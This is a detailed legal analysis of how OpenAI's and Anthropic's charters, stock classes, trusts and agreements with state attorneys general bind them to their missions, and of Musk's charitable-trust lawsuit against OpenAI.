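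Even a report delivered on time might have revealed little, because the MOU does not list what it must contain. OpenAI could fill it with medical discoveries and charitable grants. Not For Private Gain asked for details of when the SSC had used its powers, how it learned of incidents, what staff it had and how OpenAI interpreted "safety and security". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organizations would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The public could learn more about OpenAI's safety practices from these assessments than from a report by the PBC, but they are separate from the MOU and don't replace the report.

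### The planned stock listing

OpenAI has put off its stock listing until 2027, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian report on its finances. It will probably need the money a listing would raise, since it lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Ebrahim warns, in a piece published by the Fletcher School at Tufts University, that a listing would increase the pressure to make money for shareholders.

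OpenAI has not published a plan for the Class N stock or the SSC's approval right after a listing, and the MOU does not end either when the company goes public. New investors would buy shares in a company whose directors the Foundation appoints and whose certificate requires those directors to ignore stockholders' returns on safety issues. Underwriters who thought those terms would lower the share price could ask OpenAI to change them, but the change would need the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation would also have to notify California before agreeing to reduce its Class N rights. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm in advance that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive.

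A listing could also settle some of the uncertainty about those rights. US securities rules require a company that sells shares to the public to file its certificate and its material contracts. If OpenAI's lawyers judge the SSC's contract to be material, the public will be able to read what the committee must approve.

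## Does anything in Anthropic's documents oblige it to act on its purpose?

Anthropic's directors must balance its purpose against the stockholders' financial interests, as Delaware law requires of every public benefit corporation (PBC). The purpose clause doesn't require any specific action for humanity's benefit, such as delaying a release. To protect its purpose, Anthropic has relied mainly on deciding who holds power. A trust with no financial stake elects directors, the founders control most stockholder votes, and outside investors have little say. These people can put the mission first, but it is much less clear that anyone could force them to.

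### The purpose clause

In its first certificate of incorporation, from 2021, Anthropic stated its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked AI companies' safety practices, obtained the certificates from Delaware and published them. In later versions, Anthropic replaced the quoted phrase with humanity's long-term benefit. It kept that wording on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for its planned public share sale, where the purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

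The older phrase would have suited almost any useful software. The newer one better supports directors in a decision that deprives people of a benefit now, such as withholding a helpful model for a year, in return for safety later. It is also harder to test decisions against the newer phrase, because a director can defend most choices by predicting their effects decades ahead.

Both versions make building advanced AI part of the purpose, and "responsible" limits only how Anthropic builds it. Under this clause, a director could easily justify a long delay but would have more trouble justifying leaving the field, even if she thought that would be best for humanity. Anthropic's purpose contains no promise like OpenAI's to stop competing with a safer rival.

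The Delaware statute makes the clause binding on Anthropic's directors, but not on the trustees who elect some of them or on the founders when they vote their stock. Otherwise, the duty is the usual one for a Delaware PBC. Directors can rank the three interests as they see fit, and the safe harbor protects almost any informed and disinterested decision. Only stockholders who meet the threshold in section 367 can sue, and the realistic remedies are an injunction or a declaration.

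In its S-1, Anthropic tells investors that "we are required to balance" the three interests, whereas *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) stressed the board's "legal latitude". Both descriptions are accurate, because the board must balance the interests but has latitude over the result. Anthropic concluded from this, much as the critics of OpenAI's restructuring did, that the PBC form does not make directors accountable to the public. In 2023 it gave this as a reason for creating the trust.

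Elsewhere in its filings, the company uses softer verbs. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying "we strive to help bring humanity safely" into an era of transformative AI, a commitment it can keep even if the effort fails.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed to list its Class A common stock on Nasdaq. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 2, and trading began on November 19. Class A is one of five classes of common stock, and the other four determine most of the matters that Class A holders can't control.

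The terms in the table come from the cover of the S-1, and the later details come from thezvi, a newsletter that went through the filing at length, and *Anthropic*, a Libnanews article about the final prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share on general matters | It has no expiry |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
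| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who fill a majority of the board's seats | Under conditions of its own |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | When too few founders remain, or Founder LLC dissolves |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | When Class F ends |

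Class T, F and E shares carry no right to dividends or other economic benefits. The single Class F share always has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. These matters include electing the directors the trust doesn't choose.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control the Class F share alone. According to Libnanews, each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC and a majority normally decides, though some decisions need more. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, would need two of the other five founders to carry a vote of all seven. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in proportion to the Class A votes, which leaves the result to ordinary stockholders. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei also votes the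 shares of two charities.

The founders' interests are mixed. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some stock options. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce the personal loss to about $400 million. That is still a lot of money, but people this rich may care more about which company leads the field.

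The founders could keep control for a long time. Libnanews reports that Class F begins to lapse when fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic then waits another 450 days before it takes the share back without payment, so the process would take about a year and a half from the departure that triggered it. *Antropico*, the Italian edition of the same article, puts the threshold at three founders, so four or five of the seven would have to leave, depending on which edition is right. All seven have stayed since they founded the company in 2021.

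The trust keeps its Class T share after Class F lapses, and gains influence because the founders lose their votes. Class A holders would then elect the remaining directors, but could not replace all of them at once. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on the filing, explains that the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms protect the company from a hostile buyer, and also protect directors from stockholders who think the directors have neglected the mission.

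### The seventh director

The LTBT's majority on the board depends on a seat it doesn't fully control. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten version of the Associated Press report, describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors, and the other stockholders elect three, with the founders holding most of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but Anthropic can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

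The trustees are therefore sure of choosing three of the seven directors. To choose a fourth, they need the agreement of a committee that includes Daniela Amodei, a founder. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a listed company's directors, which would exclude her. KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust has the power to elect most of the board. This exemption allows Amodei to help veto the trustees' choice of a fourth director.

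There is a reasonable case for a shared appointment, because the seventh director may have to settle arguments between the trust's directors and the founders' directors, and both sides are more likely to accept a decision from someone they agreed on. It also guards against trustees who lose their judgment. But it means the trust shares the choice of the majority, so Anthropic's statement that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors needs that qualification.

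A board seat that the trust has the right to fill can also stay empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the board on October 7, weeks before Anthropic went public. The trust already had the right to elect a majority, four of the seven directors, but had filled only three seats. Its directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three were the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred stockholders elected. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, Dario Amodei could break a tie.

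### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that it expects to bring in tens of billions of dollars. The trustees think the model's safeguards are too weak and want to stop the release. All seven founders want to go ahead.

The trustees can't order a halt to a model launch themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the trust exercises its authority through the makeup of the board and has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Libnanews describes the trust's role as appointing directors and giving advice. The trustees can write to Dario Amodei to explain their concerns, but he can still launch the model, so at this stage the founders' decision stands.

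A majority of the board could stop him by ordering a delay or appointing another chief executive. The trustees would ask the directors they elected to propose one or the other. Those directors might refuse, because they owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, not to the trustees, and they might agree with the founders after reading the same test results. The trustees could then remove the three they elect directly and choose people who share their view. If the founders disputed the change, the trust could ask the Court of Chancery to decide who held the seats under section 225 of the Delaware Code, and the trustees should win that case.

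They now have three votes, and the founders have three through the directors their Class F share can elect, so the seventh director decides. If she supports a delay, the board can stop the release by four votes to three, and the founders can't simply vote her out. If she supports the release, the founders prevail again, because the trustees can't remove her unless the nominating committee consents. An empty seat also favors the founders, because a motion to delay needs a majority and fails on a tie, even if the chief executive no longer has a casting vote.

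Suppose the seventh director sides with the trustees. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the founders would need their employees' support. According to the same newsletter, employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those who pledged the most would have the most influence. Those employees may well care about the mission, but they may also believe, as the founders do in this example, that releasing the model serves it.

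OpenAI's employees had no vote when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but they reversed the decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal role in any similar dispute. This could make a dispute between the trust and the founders more orderly, and would let employees who support the trustees block the founders without resigning. But all the employees work for the founders, and the value of their remaining shares depends partly on the release.

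The founders can also act faster than the trustees. Anthropic can release a model in a day, while the trustees may need weeks to replace directors and persuade the seventh director. By then, millions of people might be using the model. The board could still withdraw it, but it could not undo the harm, and customers would still know that the model had existed.

A lawsuit over the balancing duty would be little help. The trust owns one share, which has no economic rights and which the trustees can't sell. That share is far less than 2% of the company, and a court seems very unlikely to value it at $2 million. The trust could sue to protect its own right to elect directors, but to challenge the release itself as a failure to balance, it would apparently need Class A stockholders to join it.

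### What the trustees must do

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the trust must use its powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances stockholders' interests with those of the public. This duty is mandatory and falls on trustees who own no shares in the company. The later S-1 uses a weaker phrase, saying that Anthropic created the trust "to help ensure" a responsible balance. That phrase describes the company's intention in creating the trust and does not cancel any duty in the trust agreement, the contract-like document that governs the trustees.

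Even the stronger wording leaves the trustees considerable freedom, because they must promote balance, the same undefined standard that applies to the directors. A trustee could meet it by electing people with AI safety experience who would examine every release, or by electing experienced executives and leaving them alone. thezvi thinks the trust has done something like the latter, and calls it a good governance body, "not an AI safety body".

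That criticism may underrate the directors. Hastings and Narasimhan have run large companies, and an outsider with that experience might find it easier than a safety researcher would to tell a chief executive he is wrong. KSL reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Still, they would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous, and the trustees apparently did not have to elect anyone who could check the staff's answer.

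Whatever duty the trustees have is hard to enforce. Anthropic described the LTBT as a purpose trust, which exists to carry out an aim and has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected that aim. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust. The agreement gives the same right to stockholder groups that have held a large enough stake for long enough.

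Neither the company nor its large stockholders are well placed to protect the mission. The company would have to sue the body that elects many of its directors, and its managers would have little reason to do so if the trustees were leaving them alone. Large stockholders are more likely to complain that the trustees did too much than too little. If the trustees left a seat empty for a year or never asked about a dangerous model, the people most affected could do nothing about it under these terms. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so they can choose whether to replace a colleague who does no work.

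The trust agreement could have named an enforcer with an interest in safety, such as a university or a charity. One argument against doing so is that trustees might act defensively if outsiders could sue them, and few qualified people would serve without pay or a financial stake if they risked years in court. But these concerns would also apply to suits by stockholders, which the agreement allows.

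### What the prospectus settled

Stein-Perlman made the best-known criticism of the trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Anthropic had disclosed that stockholders with a large enough supermajority could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but not how large the supermajority had to be. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to reach the threshold, and that this possibility alone could discourage the trustees from doing anything investors disliked. Anthropic had not published the agreement, and he suspected that the details would look bad.

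The company said the trust was an experiment and called the supermajority a "failsafe" in case the trustees acted unwisely or the design turned out badly. The required majority would increase as the trust gained the right to elect more directors, since by then Anthropic would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. This is a sensible reason for an override, but it doesn't explain why the public could not know the numbers.

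The listing addressed the concern about Amazon and Google fairly well. Both hold Class N stock, which ordinarily has no vote, and Rijo reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering. These companies still have influence as suppliers and customers.

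Stein-Perlman had also complained that Anthropic would not say who sat on its board or whether the trust had elected anyone. Those facts are now public. The trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who has worked in global health, and the trust chose three of the directors serving when the company listed.

Stein-Perlman's central question was whether the trust could do anything that stockholders opposed. The answer now depends on which stockholders object. Ordinary investors together hold at most 49.9% of the general votes and have no evident way to overrule the trustees. The founders and employees do have a way, if thezvi is right. The danger that worried Stein-Perlman therefore now comes from the people who run the company rather than from outside investors. That is an improvement if the main threat to the mission is a fund manager who wants higher returns, but it doesn't help if the threat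 is founders who sincerely believe they must release a dangerous model before a rival does.

The override has also been hard to trace. loops found nothing in the certificate in force in early October 2026 that would let other stockholders overrule the trust. It let them convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at that date. Read alone, the certificate made the trust look much safer than Anthropic's own account suggested.

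### If someone else obtained the Class T share

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust. According to KSL, the filing says the aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The report then describes a term that sounds unusually strict, which would require Anthropic's directors to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" if someone not bound by the mission obtained the Class T stock.

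KSL quotes only those seven words of the term, and "require" is the reporters' word. If the full provision matches their description, it is mandatory, but its force depends on which provisions the directors must follow. If these are the purpose clause and the statutory duty to balance, as seems most likely, the term adds very little, because Anthropic's directors already have those duties no matter who elected them. A provision that forbade the directors to sell the company's most capable models, or required them to keep a safety committee, would be much more valuable.

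The term also appears to bind the directors but not the new holder. Suppose a sovereign wealth fund somehow acquired the Class T share. It could elect directors who thought that the fastest possible progress was best for humanity. Those directors could read the safety reports, record their reasons and release every model on schedule while still following the provisions on Anthropic's purpose. The former trustees would have no say.

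A transfer of this kind is unlikely while the trust exists, since the trustees can't sell the share. It could matter more if the trust dissolved or a court had to appoint a replacement. The term would then have some use as evidence, because a stockholder suing a board that had openly abandoned the mission could point out that Anthropic had foreseen this situation and told investors that the purpose would survive it.

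### Warnings to investors

Under US securities law, investors can sue a company whose prospectus misled them about something important. Companies protect themselves by listing the risks they face, and Anthropic lists its own mission among them.

Anthropic warned in an early draft of the prospectus that its governance could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reports that the company gave a similar warning in the registration statement, saying it might delay or abandon opportunities because of its purpose, even when this reduced near-term value for stockholders. Anthropic also cautioned that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders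 to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

These warnings work like the purple notice on OpenAI's old investor paperwork. A stockholder who loses money because Anthropic held back a model will have trouble claiming she wasn't warned. But the warnings again use the word "may", so Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything, and a stockholder who bought shares because she hoped it would be cautious gains no right from them.

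Public benefit corporations that list their shares commonly also warn that they may fail to achieve their stated purpose. This protects them from that second stockholder. If the company later harms the public, she can't easily say it guaranteed that it wouldn't. Together the two warnings protect the company whichever way it decides, much as the duty to balance does.

The warnings still help the mission somewhat. Investors who read them and still paid $83 a share have less reason to feel cheated by a costly delay, and managers can remind them of what they accepted. This may matter more in daily business than any lawsuit. But thezvi concluded from the whole filing that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, to look as much like a normal company as possible. Investors who formed the same impression would be less patient.

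Anthropic's obligations to its suppliers are far more definite than its obligations to humanity. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, found that Anthropic had committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, "regardless of actual usage". Those are duties of conduct, with fixed sums and creditors who would sue. Rijo reports that Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. If the board delayed a model for a year, Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing and might lose some of the funding it had expected to use for those payments.

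Anthropic could afford to delay a release for some time, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the offering. The contracts do not force it to release a model either. They do set out enforceable costs for waiting, whereas releasing too early would mostly harm people who have no contract with the company.

### "As long as is necessary"

On the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary". Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, had told Ortutay that the "real test" of Anthropic's commitment would come when the public benefit became costly. Amodei's promise would matter most in such a case, when a model was ready to sell but not yet safe.

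The purpose clause would allow Anthropic's directors to approve a long delay. They could cite the long-term benefit of humanity, and the risk factors would help protect them from disappointed investors. But the clause doesn't oblige them to wait. If Amodei decided after a month that the company had waited long enough, the directors could accept his judgment without breaching any duty, provided they had informed themselves.

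The trust can't hold him to the promise directly. It could elect directors who would try to, but they would also have to persuade the seventh director. Founder LLC's votes give him some protection from stockholders who want him to hurry, but those votes would protect him equally if he chose to hurry.

A firmer commitment would most naturally go in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models. But the company can rewrite that policy, and earlier in 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause. California's SB 53 holds developers only to what their published frameworks contain, so it would not cover a spoken promise on listing day.

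The phrase is also too open to enforce, because it includes no standard for judging when the necessary time has passed and leaves the company to decide. According to Rzeczpospolita, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 shortly before the listing and said that both had passed rigorous tests of safety and alignment. Anthropic may have taken as long as necessary, but an outsider who doubted it could not use Amodei's words to obtain the test results or a second opinion.

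Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding. An Anthropic investor might have a slightly better argument if she could show that she relied on Amodei's promise when she bought her shares. She would still have to prove that the promise was misleading when he made it, which usually means showing that he did not intend to keep it. She would also need to have lost money, but a premature release might well raise the share price.

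## Can an attorney general, a donor or a member of the public compel a developer to keep its mission?

An attorney general can sue to hold a charity to its purpose, and OpenAI has a charity at the top of its structure. A donor can sometimes enforce the conditions of her own gift. A member of the public generally needs the attorney general's permission to sue. All three kinds of suit depend on charitable property, so they hardly apply to Anthropic, which has no charitable parent.

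### Why charities have a public enforcer

A donor to a charity usually keeps no financial interest in the money. The directors can't take it for themselves, and the people it is supposed to help may be too numerous to organize. If the directors spent it on something else, nobody would have both a reason and a right to complain. The law therefore treats a charity's purpose as a duty and makes the state attorney general responsible for enforcing it on the public's behalf.

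According to the California Attorney General's memorandum of understanding (MOU) with OpenAI's nonprofit, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives his office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation, and protecting their assets. The Act also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI's Delaware nonprofit does.

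The Act also lets the attorney general investigate a charity and demand its records before deciding whether to sue. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the nonprofit, so the attorney general can demand the committee's minutes from before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Delaware's attorney general has similar authority over charities formed there. She can ask the Court of Chancery to block a transaction that would defeat a charity's purpose, or to make the directors restore assets they have misused. Section 284 of the Delaware Code also lets her ask the court to revoke the certificate of a corporation that abuses its powers. A court would be very unlikely to revoke the certificate of OpenAI's nonprofit over a safety decision, because that would close the charity whose purpose the court was trying to protect.

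To change a developer's conduct, an attorney general must usually act through the charity that controls it. Suppose a charity elected the board of Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, and the board released the company's dangerous model to earn $2 billion. The attorney general owns no Larkfield stock, so she couldn't sue over the board's duty to balance. But she could sue the charity's directors for tolerating the release. A court could then order them to use their power over Larkfield's board, or remove any who refused.

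An attorney general has standing and a reason to sue, but she would still have to prove that the charity's directors had failed in their duty, which is harder when the mission is vague. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware Supreme Court judged a charity's directors by the standards of corporate law, which are more lenient than those for trustees. Informed and honest directors would have a strong defence here too.

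### Directors, relators and people with a special interest

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who besides the attorney general can sue over a breach of charitable trust: the charity itself, any of its officers or directors, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and relators. Relators are private people whom the attorney general permits to sue in the state's name.

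A relator normally pays for the case, but the attorney general controls it and can end it. This arrangement would suit an advocacy group that has money and technical expertise but no standing of its own. The group would still depend on the attorney general, who can refuse or withdraw permission to avoid confronting a company.

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, several trustees of a medical college sued to stop their colleagues from converting it to conventional medicine. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which reproduces a ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, explains why the California Supreme Court let the case proceed. It was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official, and trustees are few and already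 responsible for the charity's affairs. To protect charities from harassing suits by the general public, the court limited the right to sue to people with a "special interest" in the trust.

The ruling in Musk's case extends these rules to OpenAI. The company argued that section 5142 could not apply to a nonprofit formed in Delaware. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and had its headquarters and main activities there.

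If other courts accept that reasoning, a single director of the OpenAI Foundation could sue to stop the rest from abandoning the mission. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who don't sit on the PBC's board, would be the most likely to try. They would not need to own stock, and they know much more than an outsider about what the company has told its board. Another provision, section 5223, lets a director ask a court to remove a fellow director. In a court filing of April 10, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that Musk, a former donor and former director, could not use that provision. A serving director could use it, although she would have to sue her fellow directors and might lose her seat before the case ended.

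### Why Anthropic is mostly out of reach

Anthropic's purpose clause resembles a charity's, but the company's money comes from investors and customers. The "public benefit corporations" mentioned in California's Act are a type of nonprofit, so the term doesn't cover for-profit companies that are called PBCs in Delaware.

Delaware's attorney general has some powers over every corporation in the state, including the power to seek an injunction against unauthorized business and the power to seek revocation of the corporation's charter. Neither fits a dispute about Anthropic's mission very well. Anthropic's charter authorizes it to develop and sell AI models, and a reckless release would ordinarily use that authority badly without exceeding it.

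A more promising argument involves the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects some of Anthropic's directors. Under the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law that the judge in Musk's case followed, charitable purposes include those "beneficial to the community". The LTBT exists to promote humanity's long-term benefit. If a court classified it as a charitable trust, Delaware's attorney general could sue trustees who neglected their duties. Anthropic could reply that the trust helps to govern a business that earns profits for private investors, and nobody is known to have tested the argument. Even a successful suit would concern only the trustees' choice of directors and would not directly stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

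### California's agreement with OpenAI

The MOU gives California's attorney general access to OpenAI that charity law alone would not. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter, or more often if necessary. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission. The office can therefore question the company regularly without opening an investigation. It also receives a copy of the unpublished contract on the SSC's approval right.

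The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must contain all the material facts, and the 21 days don't start until it does. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal and charge the nonprofit for their reasonable costs.

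Under these terms, the attorney general can't veto a change. If he objects, he has three weeks to persuade the nonprofit or ask a court to intervene. None of the four kinds of change involves releasing a model, so this provision doesn't require OpenAI to send a notice before it releases one, even a dangerous one.

The MOU contains both representations and promises by OpenAI. OpenAI's commitments appear under the heading "Representations", followed by the words "It is therefore agreed". A representation is a statement on which someone else relies, and a promise commits a party to do something. The attorney general's agreement not to object to the restructuring depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, so he could argue that he was no longer bound by it if a representation proved false. If OpenAI broke a promise, he could ask a court to make it perform.

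| Subject | Key words in the MOU | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change in the mission | The nonprofit "will provide" it | A promise. A court could block the change until the nonprofit gave notice. |
| Annual public report | The PBC "will provide" it | A promise about a subsidiary. A court could order the nonprofit to see that the PBC published it. |
| Mission-only duty on safety | The certificate "contains" it | A representation. It stays true even if directors disobey the clause. |
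| SSC's power to halt a release | The committee "has and will continue to have" it | Both. A court could restore the power but would have little basis for ordering its use. |
| The nonprofit's charitable purpose | The board "shall cause" the nonprofit to carry it out | A promise as broad as the purpose itself. |

If the PBC's directors considered profit when they made a safety decision, they would breach the certificate's mission-only duty. But OpenAI's representation that the certificate contains this duty would still be true. The attorney general would therefore have to argue that the nonprofit's directors broke their own promise to support the mission by not holding the PBC's directors accountable.

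The only parties to the MOU are the attorney general and the nonprofit. The nonprofit's subsidiaries are included in the definition of "OpenAI" but not in that of "Parties." Both sides agreed on the document on October 27, 2025, a day before Delaware approved the PBC's certificate of incorporation. A deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's for-profit companies signed it for the nonprofit.

The attorney general would therefore sue the nonprofit first, even over something the PBC had failed to do. The nonprofit's control of the PBC's board makes this less of a problem. He could also argue that the PBC accepted the terms by going ahead with a restructuring that depended on them, but going through the nonprofit is simpler.

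Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction both parties accepted in advance. The MOU sets no penalty for a breach. Damages would make little sense, since California would struggle to show a financial loss and the payment might come out of charitable funds. An order to do something specific is more realistic. A judge could easily order the nonprofit to have the PBC publish its annual report, but would have much more trouble enforcing a general instruction to make AI benefit humanity.

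Neither side can end the MOU without the other's written consent, which makes it much more durable than a policy on OpenAI's website. But the public has no say in whether it ends. A future attorney general who was friendlier to OpenAI could agree to terminate it, and its text doesn't require a judge's approval.

The attorney general also reserved all his rights. He agreed not to object to this restructuring, on certain conditions, but he can still sue if the nonprofit's directors later breach their charitable duties in a way the MOU doesn't cover.

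Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings instead issued a Statement of No Objection, which Not For Private Gain groups with the MOU as the "restructuring agreements". It records her decision not to challenge the transaction. If OpenAI ignored a condition, such as advance notice of significant governance changes, Jennings could reconsider her position and sue under charity law. She would probably need to prove that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties, whereas California could rely on the broken agreement itself. But directors who had disregarded a condition she had relied on would struggle to convince a judge that they had acted loyally.

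### Musk's claim to a charitable trust

Elon Musk's lawsuit is the most serious attempt so far by a private person to enforce an AI developer's original purpose. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and he later added Microsoft. According to OpenAI, he originally made 26 claims. The most important claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which arises when someone gives property intending it to serve a charitable purpose.

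A donor enforces the terms of their own gift, which may differ considerably from the mission as other people understand it. Musk said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. Neither condition is about safety, and an order enforcing the second might have forced OpenAI to publish models that nobody could then recall.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion before trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she considered it a "toss-up" whether Musk had created a trust, but she offered an early trial because an unlawful conversion could harm the public. Fortune (2025) reports that she was inclined to stop the conversion if the trust existed. A donor's private conditions could therefore, at least in principle, have stopped the restructuring.

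The judge dismissed three derivative claims that Musk brought to recover money on the nonprofit's behalf, because he had no standing to represent it. His claims as a donor survived. OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject those too, arguing that Musk lacked standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

Gonzalez Rogers refused in January 2026. She followed precedents including a 2005 California appeals court decision about a donor who had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The donor sued after the university failed to appoint someone qualified, and the court held that the donor could enforce the gift even though the attorney general could too. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk could likewise enforce any conditions he had attached to his gifts.

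OpenAI also objected that much of Musk's money had passed through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard, which legally own the money and distribute it on the donor's advice. The judge thought this made no difference, because the funds had followed Musk's advice. She reasoned that if it did make a difference, a large share of charitable gifts would become harder to enforce.

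The judge left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached any conditions to his donations. Under the Restatement, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, can. Musk had written in September 2017 that he would stop funding OpenAI without a firm commitment to remain a nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". This evidence helped Musk, but he had already given most of the money by the time it was written.

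The parties also disputed what Musk could win. In January he asked the court to make the nonprofit pay him more than $100 billion. On April 7, three weeks before the trial, he asked for the gains to go to the nonprofit instead. He also asked the court to remove Altman, reverse the October 2025 restructuring, and supervise future product releases and fundraising.

OpenAI objected that Musk was again trying to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. When a donor sues to recover a charity's losses, the defendants can argue that only the charity or the attorney general may make that request. A donor who instead seeks money for himself has a personal claim, but winning would take money away from the charity.

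OpenAI also argued that court supervision would displace the "ongoing supervisory role" of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That was a reasonable answer to Musk, but having made it, OpenAI would find it harder to object if either attorney general later sued.

### The trial and its outcome

Fortune (2026) reported that by the eve of trial, Musk's case against OpenAI had narrowed to two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust. Nine jurors heard the case, but their verdict was advisory, so the judge had to make the final decision.

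The main dispute about timing was when Musk should have realized what OpenAI was doing. Altman had sent him the proposed terms of OpenAI's for-profit partnership in 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in 2019. In 2020, Musk publicly wrote that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden important details, and that he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment.

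On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The cutoff was August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. They never decided whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached it. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted unfairly by trying to hire its employees for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

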